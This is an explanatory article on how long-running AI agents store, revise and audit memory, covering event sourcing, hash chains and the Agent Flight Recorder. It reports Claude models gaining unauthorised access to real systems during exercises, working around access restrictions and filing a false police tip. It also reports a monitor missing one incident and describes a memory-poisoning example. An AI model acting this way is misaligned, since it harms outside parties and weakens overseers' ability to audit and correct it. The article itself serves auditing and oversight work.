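# Append-only memory and belief revision in long-running AI agents

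## What does a long-running agent remember, and why would its memory need to change?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out tasks in many steps. It reads messages and web pages, operates tools such as a calendar or a booking site, and uses the results to choose its next step. A long-running agent works for the same person or organisation for weeks or months and keeps a memory so that it can use what it learned in earlier conversations. If that memory is append-only, the agent can add entries but nobody can change or remove them, so people can later check what the agent knew and why it acted. Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner should give up or replace beliefs when new information arrives. Append-only memory conflicts with belief revision because some of what an agent stores turns out to be wrong, private or hostile.

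### Why the memory sits outside the model

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them. Anything else it needs for a task must be in its context window, the limited stretch of text it reads before each reply. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every session of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, begins with a fresh context window. Instructions from the user and notes Claude writes for itself carry knowledge into the next session.

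A larger context window helps only to a point. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, judges a single window far too small for what many agents must retain. Even when the material fits, models tend to overlook the middle of a long input, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Always-On Agents*. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) object in *HaluMem* that if developers instead train new facts into the weights, nobody can look up, correct or delete a single fact.

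Some agents keep no lasting memory. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, lists five, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, that treat each task as independent of the last. Ding and colleagues use the term "always-on" only for agents whose behaviour depends on state from before the current prompt. By that definition, an agent that runs once a day and reads its old notes is always-on. Running without pause isn't enough if the agent wipes its state after each request.

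### From a message to a prompt

Suppose a user called Alice writes to her agent, "I live in Lyon." The software around the model stores the message with its time and sender. This creates a source entry, a record of something the agent received. Web pages the agent reads and results its tools return are source entries too.

The next step is extraction, in which a language model reads the message and writes down whatever seems worth keeping. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems and shows that the form of these entries varies. Mem0 stores free-standing sentences such as "User is vegetarian and dairy-free". Zep stores typed relations, so it would record that Alice lives in Lyon as a LIVES_IN link from Alice to Lyon. In both cases the new entry is a derived memory, because the agent wrote it itself based on what it received.

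Summaries are derived memories that are further removed from the original messages, since a model may write them from extracted facts or older summaries. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process in ChatGPT, called dreaming, that builds a picture of the user from many past conversations. A summary of Alice's first week might read "Lives in Lyon, eats out often" and leave out the message in which she mentioned the city.

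The software must also index the entries so that it can find them later. It usually computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer, keeps important facts in plain text files and also keeps a small database of text fragments with their embeddings, according to the forensic analysis in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

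When Alice later asks where she could eat, the software computes an embedding for her question, finds the entries closest to it and copies them into the prompt. Zep searches by meaning, by keyword and along the links of its graph, then merges the rankings. With the tool described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude itself checks a directory of memory files before it starts a task and requests the relevant ones, and the developer's application carries out each request.

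Errors can enter at any of these steps. To find out where, Chen and colleagues generated long conversations for 20 invented users, marked about 15,000 facts that a memory system should store, and compared these with what commercial and open systems actually stored. Extraction accuracy was below 62% for every system they could measure, and all but one system missed more than 40% of the marked facts. Most systems also failed to make over half of the required updates, largely because they had never stored the fact that needed updating. The conversations were deliberately hard, with false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms, so the error rates may be higher than in everyday use. Still, the results make it likely that any memory with months of extracted facts contains some that were never true.

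### Six entries about Alice

Over three weeks, Alice's agent collects the following log.

| Entry | Day | Where it came from | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 1 | Alice | source entry | "I live in Lyon." |
| E2 | 2 | the agent, misreading a menu that Alice forwarded | derived memory | "Alice is vegetarian." |
| E3 | 3 | the agent, from E1 and E2 | derived memory | "Suggest vegetarian restaurants in Lyon." |
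| E4 | 5 | Alice | source entry | "My door code is 4471." |
| E5 | 8 | a web page | source entry | "Alice wants Acme Travel recommended first." |
| E6 | 20 | Alice | source entry | "I have moved to Lille." |

The log's contents, the agent's beliefs and the text the model reads on a given turn can all differ. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats each message as an observation, meaning evidence about attributes of the user such as location, health or routine. It uses "belief" to mean the assistant's best understanding of one attribute given the dialogue so far. E1 and E6 are two observations about the same attribute. After day 20 the log contains both, and the agent should believe that Alice's home is in Lille. No entry has to contain that belief, since software can compute a current view from the log whenever the agent needs one.

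The prompt may omit relevant entries even when the log is complete. If a search for "dinner near home" returns E1 and E3 but misses E6, the model reads only about Lyon. Retrieving the newer entry does not guarantee that the model will use it. Chao and colleagues built 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without explicitly contradicting it. For example, a user who once lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The best model they evaluated answered 55.2% of the test questions correctly, and systems often retrieved the new evidence but failed to act on it.

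Even the layout of the retrieved text can affect an agent's performance. *SubtleMemory* (2026) compares memory systems that give the model a flat numbered list with the same kind of memory running inside OpenClaw, which puts the recalled items and the answering instructions in different places. Performance can differ between the two setups even when the memory system and the question are comparable. Explaining an agent's action therefore requires a record of the prompt as well as the log.

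### Overwriting, superseding and erasing

An agent can update its memory in several ways when Alice moves. Overwriting replaces "Lyon" with "Lille" in the existing entry. Superseding marks E1 as replaced by E6 and keeps both entries. Erasing makes an entry's content unrecoverable, a stronger requirement than hiding the entry from searches or marking it as withdrawn.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from fixed logs to memories that agents rewrite as they go. It defines the agent's memory actions as ADD(c), UPDATE(idx, v), DELETE(idx) and RETRIEVE(q), where c is new content, idx the position of an existing item, v its replacement value and q a search query. UPDATE overwrites the old value at idx with v. Some systems learn by trial and error when to use each action, with later success at the task as the reward. Such a reward does not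 encourage the agent to keep an old value that someone might ask about in a year.

Current systems do not agree on a method, as a selection from the comparison by Zhou and colleagues shows.

| System | Where it keeps its memory | How the stored content changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | sentences in a database of embeddings | a language model issues UPDATE and DELETE commands |
| Zep | a graph of relations with timestamps | the system marks an outdated relation as invalid and keeps it |
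| LightMem | a relational database | the system appends new facts with timestamps |
| MemAgent | a short text inside the context window | a new summary replaces the old text at fixed intervals |
| MemoryOS | segments with a keyword index and embeddings | the system drops segments that are old and rarely used |

The storage medium limits how an agent can revise its memory. Ding and colleagues observe that entries are easy to delete from an index of embeddings, but the index can't be restored to its state on an earlier date. An append-only log can be replayed to recover an earlier state, but pruning it breaks the record of where later entries came from. A graph can show that one fact replaced another, though it rarely records who authorised the replacement. Of the 435 works in their survey, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, while 66 deal with forgetting and 27 with rollback,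 which means undoing decisions that rested on a bad entry. They don't present the survey as a complete count of the field, but they searched specifically for work on deletion and rollback, so the low numbers are unlikely to result from a failure to look for it.

Erasing information takes more than deleting one record, because derived memories repeat what their sources contain. Deleting a message does not delete its summary. Information can also return to memory if its source remains. Turning off memory in ChatGPT does not delete past chats, and OpenAI warns that the system may create new memories from the remaining chats if the user turns memory back on.

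### Four reasons for change

Alice's move is the simplest case. E1 was true when she wrote it and is still true of her first weeks with the agent, so the agent should stop using it for tonight's dinner but still be able to answer where she lived on day 10. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use nearly the same example, a user who moves from Sydney to San Francisco, and sum up the requirement as "retraction is not deletion". Superseding meets this requirement if the memory stores two kinds of time separately: valid time, the period in which a fact held, and recording time, the moment it was added to the memory. Alice may have moved on day 17 and mentioned it on day 20. Sometimes a fact changes without anyone sending a message. OpenAI gives the example of a note that the user is going to Singapore in July, which has to become a note about a past trip once July is over.

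E2 needs different treatment because Alice was never a vegetarian. If the memory closes E2 with an end date, as it would E1, it will still record that she avoided meat for a while and then stopped. The agent has to withdraw the claim for every date, and it doesn't need a newer fact to replace it. The memory should still record that the agent held this belief from day 2, since otherwise nobody can explain why it passed over every steakhouse in Lyon. E2 is also harder to notice than E1, because Alice announced her move but nothing in the log contradicts the misreading. The menu is a good source, and a second extraction from it could repeat the mistake.

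Alice now asks the agent to forget the door code, although it is accurate and may be useful when the agent arranges a delivery. The code must be erased from the log and from every summary, embedding and backup that contains it, because superseding or withdrawing the entry would leave "4471" readable in the log. Data protection law can require such erasure. The log could keep at most a tombstone, a marker that an entry once existed, but even that means removing content, which an append-only log is designed to prevent.

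An attacker wrote E5. It is worded as a preference, and in a memory that does not record sources it looks exactly like something Alice said. Such an entry is dangerous because its effect lasts. *ASTELD* (2026) points out that OpenClaw loads its memory files into the model's context at startup, so anyone who alters one changes the agent's behaviour from then on. The agent must stop acting on E5 at once and treat anything else from the same web page with suspicion. Erasing the entry would stop the agent from acting on it but make other suspect entries harder to find, because investigators need its text, origin and date to work out what else the attacker planted and which bookings E5 influenced. E5 should therefore be kept out of the agent's prompts but remain available to investigators.

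E3 is difficult to revise. Alice never wrote it, no later message mentions it, and two of the four reasons apply to it: it depends on E1, which is now out of date, and on E2, which was false from the start. An agent that notices only the move might rewrite it as "Suggest vegetarian restaurants in Lille", and the error from the misread menu would remain in a new entry with a recent date. An agent that notices only the misreading would go on recommending restaurants in a city Alice has left. The agent also can't reliably find such entries by searching for similar text. A search for "Lyon" turns up E3, but it would just as easily turn up a note that Alice's sister lives there, which the move does not affect; Wang and colleagues include such decoys in their tests. To tell the two apart, the memory needs lineage, a record of the entries from which the agent made each derived memory.

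## What does a record that cannot be altered let people check?

Suppose the agent booked Alice a table at a vegetarian restaurant in Lyon on day 10, and someone asks why on day 25. If the agent overwrote E1 when she moved, the memory now lists only Lille as her home. An investigator would see a booking in a city where Alice apparently doesn't live and probably conclude that the agent had ignored her address. If the agent had also rewritten E3 for Lille, no entry would mention Lyon.

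With all six entries intact, the investigator can set aside E6, which arrived on day 20, and read the five entries the agent held on day 10. Lyon was the right city, but the choice of food was wrong because of the misread menu in E2. A developer with only the overwritten memory would look for a fault in how the agent retrieves addresses, when the fault was in how it extracts facts. The dates that matter here are when the entries were recorded. If Alice mentions on day 20 that she left Lyon on day 9, the booking was useless to her, but the agent could not have known that when it booked.

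Investigators can also use an intact record to test an explanation. They can load the entries from day 10, remove E2 and run the agent again to see whether it still picks a vegetarian restaurant. Anthropic did something similar in September 2026, when it analysed incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Researchers edited the evidence a model saw and restarted it from a chosen point in the saved transcript. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted the models' own account of what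 they believed, but it withdrew that judgement after the reruns and other analyses.

A model's output varies, so reruns measure how often it behaves a certain way. In the original run, another Claude model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but in most reruns it continued.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

Such tests are worth little if someone has edited the log in the meantime, and an operator facing a complaint may have a reason to. A hash chain makes the edit detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a change of one letter gives a completely different one, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly construct a second text that has the same hash. In a chain, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it. The software then computes the entry's own hash from its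 content and that stored value together. For Alice's first three entries, with invented four-character hashes in place of the 64 characters that the widely used function SHA-256 produces, the chain looks like this:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | "I live in Lyon." | 0000 | 7a3f |
| E2 | "Alice is vegetarian." | 7a3f | c21e |
| E3 | "Suggest vegetarian restaurants in Lyon." | c21e | 90b4 |

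Now someone changes E1 to "I live in Lille." Its hash becomes e58d, but E2 still stores the old hash, 7a3f, so anyone who recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch. The forger can write e58d into E2, but that changes E2's own hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in E3. Once the forger has updated E3 too, the chain is consistent again, but it ends in 44a9 instead of 90b4. Only someone who kept a copy of 90b4 out of the forger's reach can tell that the history has been rewritten. Software can regularly save the latest hash in such a place, which engineers call anchoring. For Alice, a copy of each day's last hash on her phone might be enough.

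An intact chain doesn't show that its entries are true or that the log is complete. It preserves the misread menu in E2 as well as Alice's own words in E1, and it would also preserve the attacker's text in E5. If the agent read a second web page and the software failed to record it, the remaining entries would still link correctly. Cutting off the end of the log also leaves no broken link, which is another reason to keep the latest hash elsewhere.

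### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder built on these principles for agents that use tools. For every action, it saves what the model proposed, which safety rules were applied to the proposal, whether a human approved it, what actually ran and what changed as a result. It also saves the versions of the code involved, the agent that delegated the task, if any, and the sources the agent had retrieved. For the Lyon booking, the list of sources could show that E1 and E3 were in the prompt, which the memory log alone can't establish. However, the recorder identifies sources by a hash of their content, so an investigator still needs the original E1 and couldn't match its hash to any entry if the memory had overwritten it.

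The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning because the format differs between providers, the reasoning may contain private material, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. This omission makes incidents harder to reconstruct, since Anthropic's researchers relied mainly on such reasoning to work out what had happened in theirs. But it can also keep a monitor from being misled. A monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

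Besides chaining events, the recorder groups them into batches. It hashes the events in a batch, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains, the root of what cryptographers call a Merkle tree. To prove that a particular event belongs to a batch of 100, the operator has to disclose only that event's record and seven other hashes. The recorder then links the batches by computing

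R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}),

where M_t is the root of batch t, R_{t−1} is the linked value for the previous batch, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. If someone removes a whole batch, the next one no longer fits. Finally the software publishes R_t, which is 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain. The content of the events stays in separate encrypted storage, an arrangement that also matters for erasure.

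To find out what each layer contributes, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated a log of 10,000 artificial events and attacked it at ten positions, including the last two. These are the shares of attacks that their verifier detected:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and public anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
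| Swapping events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain's figure is 90% because it missed one position out of ten, the last event, whose hash no later event stores. The Merkle tree also detects changes to that event once the batch is complete. A fork is a second, internally consistent history that splits off from the true one, like the forged log that ends in 44a9. Only the public anchor exposed it. The simulated edits and deletions were crude because the attacker did not recompute the later hashes, so the fork results are a better guide to what a competent forger in control of the machine could do undetected.

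The protection takes little time and storage. Recording an event with every layer took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, against 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The abstract presents the totals as the overhead, although they include what plain logging already uses. At the fees the researchers assumed, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a secondary network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Larger batches cost less but leave more of the recent events unprotected. At one event per second, an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history with batches of 100, and about 17 minutes with batches of 1,000.

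Few agents will need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for audits within one organisation, though they did not test it.

Their search experiment tested how easily the relevant event could be found. They planted failures in artificial logs and looked for the safety check on a destructive command. A keyword search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the structured fields returned only the correct one. The improvement appeared when they added the fields, before they added any hashes. A log of loose text can therefore be very hard to investigate even if nobody can alter it. The researchers wrote the queries for failures they had invented, so real investigators should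 expect a smaller advantage.

The recorder can't guarantee the accuracy of anything written after an intruder takes over the machine, and it doesn't log actions that bypass it. The researchers suggest running the gateway for tool calls on hardware that can prove which code it is running, but they have not built this.

### Append-only by convention

Developers sometimes call a log append-only when the only safeguard is that their own code never changes existing entries. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format through which agents can use different memory systems, and describes its audit log as append-only "by code convention". A single function writes to the log, it only inserts rows, and nothing else in the software updates or deletes them. But the log is a table in an SQLite database, which is stored as an ordinary file, so anyone with write access to that file can alter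 or remove a row.

The convention still guards against mistakes in programs that access the file through the memory software. It does not protect against an intruder, or against an agent that can run commands on the machine that stores the file, because such an agent could edit the record of its own conduct. Munirathinam plans to chain the rows by hash, which only reveals changes or deletions after they happen, and to regularly export copies to storage that refuses requests to change or delete a record.

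The log's contents also matter. A tamper-proof list of operations might show that E1 changed on day 20 and which program changed it, but nobody can recover the word "Lyon" from the list unless it also holds the old text.

### Correcting a record without erasing it

Regulators faced the same problem with medical, pharmaceutical and financial records long before AI agents existed. *Amendment of protected health information* (2020), section 164.526 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives US patients a right to have their health records amended. Under the text, as reprinted in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a provider that accepts a request must "at a minimum" identify the affected records and append the amendment or provide a link to it. The provider can thus correct a diagnosis while leaving the doctor's original note legible, although this minimum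 requirement does not in itself prohibit a more drastic change.

An agent that followed this procedure would append "Alice is not vegetarian" and link it to E2. Because the provider has to identify every affected record, the agent would also have to link the correction to E3, and would need lineage to do so. The rule, as Bricker Graydon reproduces it, also lets a provider refuse a request if it did not create the record, unless the patient can't reasonably turn to the originator. An agent could not refuse to correct E2 on that ground, because it wrote E2 itself.

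The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, Part 11 of Title 21, requires drug makers and other companies the agency regulates to keep a time-stamped audit trail of the actions people take to create, modify or delete records. A change must not obscure the earlier information.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 originally required brokers who kept their records electronically to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2022 the commission amended the rule to also allow systems that permit changes, provided that they keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail from which brokers can re-create the original record. The amended rule is a closer model for agent memory because it lets the working record change as long as the earlier version remains recoverable. But the audit trail then needs protection, since a trail that is append-only merely by convention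 would be a weak substitute for unalterable storage. The EU's AI Act is less specific. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, it requires automatic event logs for high-risk systems but does not prescribe cryptographic protection.

All these US procedures deal with records that someone has an interest in keeping. Each would leave Alice's door code readable if applied to her log.

### Records that nobody has read

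A complete record is useful only if someone examines it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around data access restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

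According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The model had been generating example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators, but the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic could still quote the tip, so a record of it had evidently survived the ten weeks before anyone noticed it.

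Anthropic reports that its first search for the earlier cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. That search missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and they included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic could correct its first count only because it had kept the January transcripts. If it had kept only summaries of runs that looked unremarkable at the time, the wider search might have found nothing.

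## How can an agent's beliefs change if its log does not?

An agent's beliefs can change while its log stays the same if software computes them from the entries instead of storing them separately. Programmers call this method event sourcing. *Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) explains it with a program that tracks ships. An ordinary program stores each ship's current port and overwrites it when the ship moves. An event-sourced program first adds an event to a log, such as "King Roy departs San Francisco", and only events may change a ship's position. The program can therefore discard its current data and rebuild them from the log, or work out where every ship was on a past date.

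In *Immutability Changes Everything* (ACM Queue, 2015), the database engineer Pat Helland writes that "the truth is the log" and treats the database as a cache of the latest values. He distinguishes observed facts, such as a deposit, from derived facts, such as the account balance. An agent's source entries differ from its derived memories in the same way.

According to Fowler, designers can treat either the log or the current data as the official record. Greg Young (2021), in *Transcript of Greg Young's Talk at Code on the Beach 2014*, gives a reason to choose the log. A log kept alongside the data can miss a change without anyone noticing, but if the program computes its data from the log, a change that never reached the log has no effect.

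### Replaying Alice's log

Young describes current state as "a left fold of previous behaviours". A left fold starts from an initial value and applies one function to each item of a list in order, passing the result along:

S_0 = ∅, S_n = f(S_{n−1}, e_n)

Here e_n is the nth entry, S_n is the current view after that entry, and f is the rule for updating the view. To find the view on an earlier day, the software stops at the last entry it had recorded by then.

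Suppose f lets each new value replace the older one for the same attribute. On day 22 Alice complains about yet another meatless suggestion, and the agent adds an entry E7, "Withdraw E2", which makes f disregard E2. The fold gives these views:

| | Day 10 | Day 21 | Day 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries applied | E1–E5 | E1–E6 | E1–E7 |
| Home | Lyon | Lille | Lille |
| Diet | vegetarian | vegetarian | unknown |
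| Restaurants to suggest | vegetarian, in Lyon | vegetarian, in Lyon | vegetarian, in Lyon |
| Door code | 4471 | 4471 | 4471 |
| Travel agency to recommend | Acme Travel | Acme Travel | Acme Travel |

The agent's beliefs about Alice's home and diet have changed, but E1 and E2 are still in the log as written. The restaurant suggestion remains because this f treats E3 as an independent statement; to drop it, f would need E3's lineage. Acme Travel remains because f doesn't check who made a statement. "The newest value wins" is only one possible rule, and event sourcing doesn't specify which belief should win.

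A developer could rewrite f so that web pages can't set Alice's preferences, then replay the log. This would remove Acme Travel from all three columns without adding an entry. Fowler recommends fixing bugs this way, but the new replay would wrongly omit Acme Travel from the agent's view on day 10. To reconstruct that view, an investigator needs the version of f that ran that day. Young's practice preserves the old version. He never edits a projection, his term for code that computes a view from events. He writes a new one and runs it from the first event.

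New projections can also answer questions nobody had thought of when the events occurred. In Young's example, a manager asks how often customers remove an item from their cart in the five minutes before paying and buy it later. A shop that stored only final carts would have to start counting now, while a shop with a log of events can answer for its whole history. An agent's extracted facts are limited like the final carts, since they contain only what seemed worth keeping at the time. If Alice's agent later needs to know about allergies, it can reread her messages, provided it still has them.

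### Corrections as new entries

E7 corrects a mistake much as accountants do. In Young's example, someone transfers $10,000 instead of $1,000. Taking back $9,000 would fix the balance, but an auditor would have to work out what the $9,000 was for. Accountants usually reverse the full $10,000 and then enter $1,000. Programmers call such a reversing entry a compensating event. E7 names the entry it cancels, so anyone reading the log can see that the agent was wrong about Alice's diet. If E7 said only "Alice eats meat", a reader couldn't tell whether the agent had been wrong or Alice had changed her diet.

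Carrying out a reversal can be harder than recording it. Fowler points out that software can undo "add $10 to the account" by subtracting $10, but it can't undo "set the account to $110" from that instruction alone, because the instruction doesn't include the earlier balance. E2 is the second kind because it set Alice's diet to a value. If she had mentioned on day 1 that she eats everything, blanking the diet on day 22 would lose that too. The software can save the old value whenever an event replaces one, or go back to a point before E2 and replay the log without it. Fowler notes that replaying always works but may be much slower.

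A replay must not repeat the agent's actions, or Alice would get another table every time someone rebuilt the view. Fowler solves this by sending all outside communication through a gateway, which is code that blocks messages during a replay. E7 also doesn't cancel the table that the agent booked on day 10, so the agent has to cancel it itself.

Compensating events can't erase the door code. That takes another method, such as crypto-shredding, in which someone destroys the key to an encrypted entry.

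### Long logs and old formats

Replaying every entry for each question would be slow after a few months, so Young saves a snapshot of the view from time to time. The software finds the latest snapshot and applies only the entries that follow it. The snapshot stays correct because the entries it was built from never change, but a new version of f makes it useless and requires a replay from the start. With a snapshot taken after E6, Alice's agent needs to apply only E7. But E7 refers back to E2, so the snapshot must record which entry each value came from.

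Young also advises keeping a separate stream of events for each object, so that a typical replay covers perhaps 20 events. Separating streams is harder for an agent's memory because derived memories combine subjects. E3 depends on both Alice's home and her diet, so a stream for either one alone would lack some of the events behind it.

Young told his audience in 2014 that if all their data fitted on a microSD card, they never needed to delete any of it, because storage was getting cheaper. An agent's text messages would easily fit on one. Helland agrees that cheap storage makes permanent records affordable, but warns that systems built on unchangeable files may copy the same data many times.

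Old entries must also remain readable after the software changes. Young raised this problem again in a talk covered by InfoQ's *Versioning of Events in Event Sourced Systems* (2017). Suppose a later version of Alice's agent expects every address to have a country. Rewriting E1 would break the hash chain, so the software can instead add "France" each time it reads the entry. Whizbang, an event-sourcing library, calls this upcasting in its documentation (*Event upcasting*). Developers then have to keep the conversion code for as long as they keep the log.

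### Two answers about day 17

On day 30 Alice mentions that she actually moved on day 15, and the agent records this as E8. Someone then asks two questions about day 17:

- Where did Alice live on day 17? She lived in Lille.
- Where did the agent think she lived on day 17? It thought she lived in Lyon.

To answer both questions, the memory must store the valid time and the recording time of each statement. Let home(v, r) be Alice's home on day v according to the entries recorded up to day r. The software ignores every entry recorded after day r, applies f to the rest to build a timeline of addresses, and looks up day v. The first answer is home(17, 30) and the second is home(17, 17).

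| Entries recorded up to | Home on day 10 | Home on day 17 |
|---|---|---|
| day 17 | Lyon | Lyon |
| day 21 | Lyon | Lyon |
| day 30 | Lyon | Lille |

The day-21 row depends on a default date for Alice's move. E6 reads "I have moved to Lille" and gives no date, so f uses day 20, the day she mentioned it.

Fowler (2005), in *Temporal Patterns*, gives a similar example from payroll. A company pays an employee $100 a day and runs its payroll on 25 February. On 15 March it learns that the rate rose to $211 from 15 February, and on 4 April it learns that the new rate was actually $255. The company has now held three beliefs about the employee's rate on 25 February. It needs the latest, $255, to calculate next month's correction, but a tax inspector asking about the February cheque needs to know that the company believed the rate was $100 when it ran the payroll.

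Fowler adds that there is no reason to backdate the recording time except to commit fraud. An append-only log suits this rule because the order of the entries gives the recording time. Each entry states its own valid time, so a late correction is just another entry. Arkency's *Fixing the past and dealing with the future using bi-temporal EventSourcing* explains that Rails Event Store, an event-sourcing library, stores the time the program published an event in one field and the time the event takes effect in another, valid_at.

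E8 only shortens Alice's time in Lyon, whereas E7 withdraws her vegetarianism for every date.

People seldom state valid times as neatly as Alice does. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, gives the example of "last Friday", whose meaning depends on when someone said it. An agent that extracts facts from old messages must count back from the date of the message, because using the extraction date could place the event weeks too late. One system in the survey, TReMu, has the model write short programs to calculate the dates.

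Fowler doubts that every system needs to record both times throughout. To explain a bill, he would rather have the program save a detailed trace of the calculation as it runs. An agent could similarly save a copy of the prompt behind each action. A copy from day 17 would show that the agent had Lyon as Alice's address, but not where she really lived.

### When a language model does part of the work

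The replays so far assume that f gives the same result each time. In an agent, a language model writes the extracted facts and summaries, and it may word them differently the second time. Suppose Alice's agent kept only the source entries and recomputed its derived memories whenever it needed them. A second reading of the menu might produce "Alice likes salads", and nobody could tell why the agent booked a vegetarian restaurant on day 10. The software therefore has to record what the model wrote at the time.

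Fowler described a simpler version of the problem in 2005. A program that looked up an exchange rate on 5 December needs the same rate when it replays the event on 20 December. His solution is a gateway that saves the answers to outside queries and returns them during a replay. Yohei Nakajima's *The Log is the Agent* (2026) applies this solution to language models. His open-source program ActiveGraph treats an append-only log as the agent's official record and computes a graph of objects and relations from it. Pieces of code called behaviors respond to changes in the graph. A behavior may call a model or a tool, and ActiveGraph adds whatever the behavior produces to the log as new events.

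To make replays reliable, behaviors must follow what Nakajima calls a determinism contract. A behavior may not read the clock or generate random numbers or identifiers on its own. It may reach files and networks only through ActiveGraph's own functions, and it may not depend on shared data that can change between runs. Calling a model would break the contract, so ActiveGraph calls the model only on the first run. It stores the answer under a hash of the whole request, which covers the instructions, the messages, the model's name, the available tools and the required output format. On a replay, it computes the hash again and uses the stored answer.

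ActiveGraph detects violations of the contract during a strict replay, not in advance. The replay runs the behaviors again, compares each event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. A behavior that reads the clock would fail a strict replay but pass a permissive one, which is the default when loading a run. A permissive replay accepts recorded events as they are and calls the model only for requests that have changed.

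An investigator can also fork a run by copying the log up to some event and continuing differently from there. If a fork of a 200-step run changes a setting at step 150, it can reuse the stored answers for the first 149 steps without calling the model again. The stored answers are less help if the investigator wants to know what the agent would have done without E2. Removing E2 changes the hash of every prompt that contained it, so the model has to answer those prompts again.

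Nakajima's demonstration researches three companies and produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs produced byte-for-byte identical logs. Both runs used prepared answers instead of a live model, so the match shows that the bookkeeping works, but not how ActiveGraph would perform over months of real use. *Decision4Rec* (2026) describes a recommendation system designed to run on ActiveGraph and notes that a model hosted by another company may not give the same answer twice. The paper's experiments did not test ActiveGraph's replay because they took the stored answers from outside its event log.

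ActiveGraph cannot yet resume from a snapshot, so it would have to replay every event in a million-event run. An agent that did one job the size of the demonstration every day would reach a million events in about four years. Recording the model's output also creates more copies of personal data, so anyone erasing Alice's door code must also erase it from every stored answer that mentions it.

A perfect replay also reproduces the agent's mistakes. If it uses the stored answer, it will treat the forwarded menu as proof of vegetarianism every time. A better model might interpret the menu correctly, but that interpretation is a new belief, which the agent should add to the log with its own recording time. Otherwise, if extraction improves in June, the agent will appear to have already held the corrected belief in May.

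### Graphiti, Claude memory stores and SSGM

ActiveGraph follows event sourcing closely. Other designs let the working memory change and keep its past in different ways.

| Design | What the agent reads | What happens when Alice moves | What preserves the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep/Graphiti | facts in a graph | the software gives the Lyon fact an end date | closed facts and the original messages |
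| Claude memory stores | text files | the agent rewrites a file | a saved version for each change |
| SSGM | a changeable graph | the software adds the Lille fact if it passes a check | an append-only log |

Graphiti, the open-source engine behind Zep, stores four timestamps with each fact, according to *ElephantBroker* (2026), a paper on another memory system. Two mark the start and end of the period in which the fact was true, and two record when the system created and expired it. After E6, the link from Alice to Lyon would be valid from day 1 to day 20, so the agent could still say where she lived on day 10. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a user has moved since February.

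E8 is a harder test of this design. If the software changed the end date from day 20 to day 15, the graph would no longer show that the agent had dated the move to day 20. To keep that record, the software would have to expire the old Lyon fact and create a second one with the corrected period. Either way, investigators could go back to the original messages, which Graphiti also stores.

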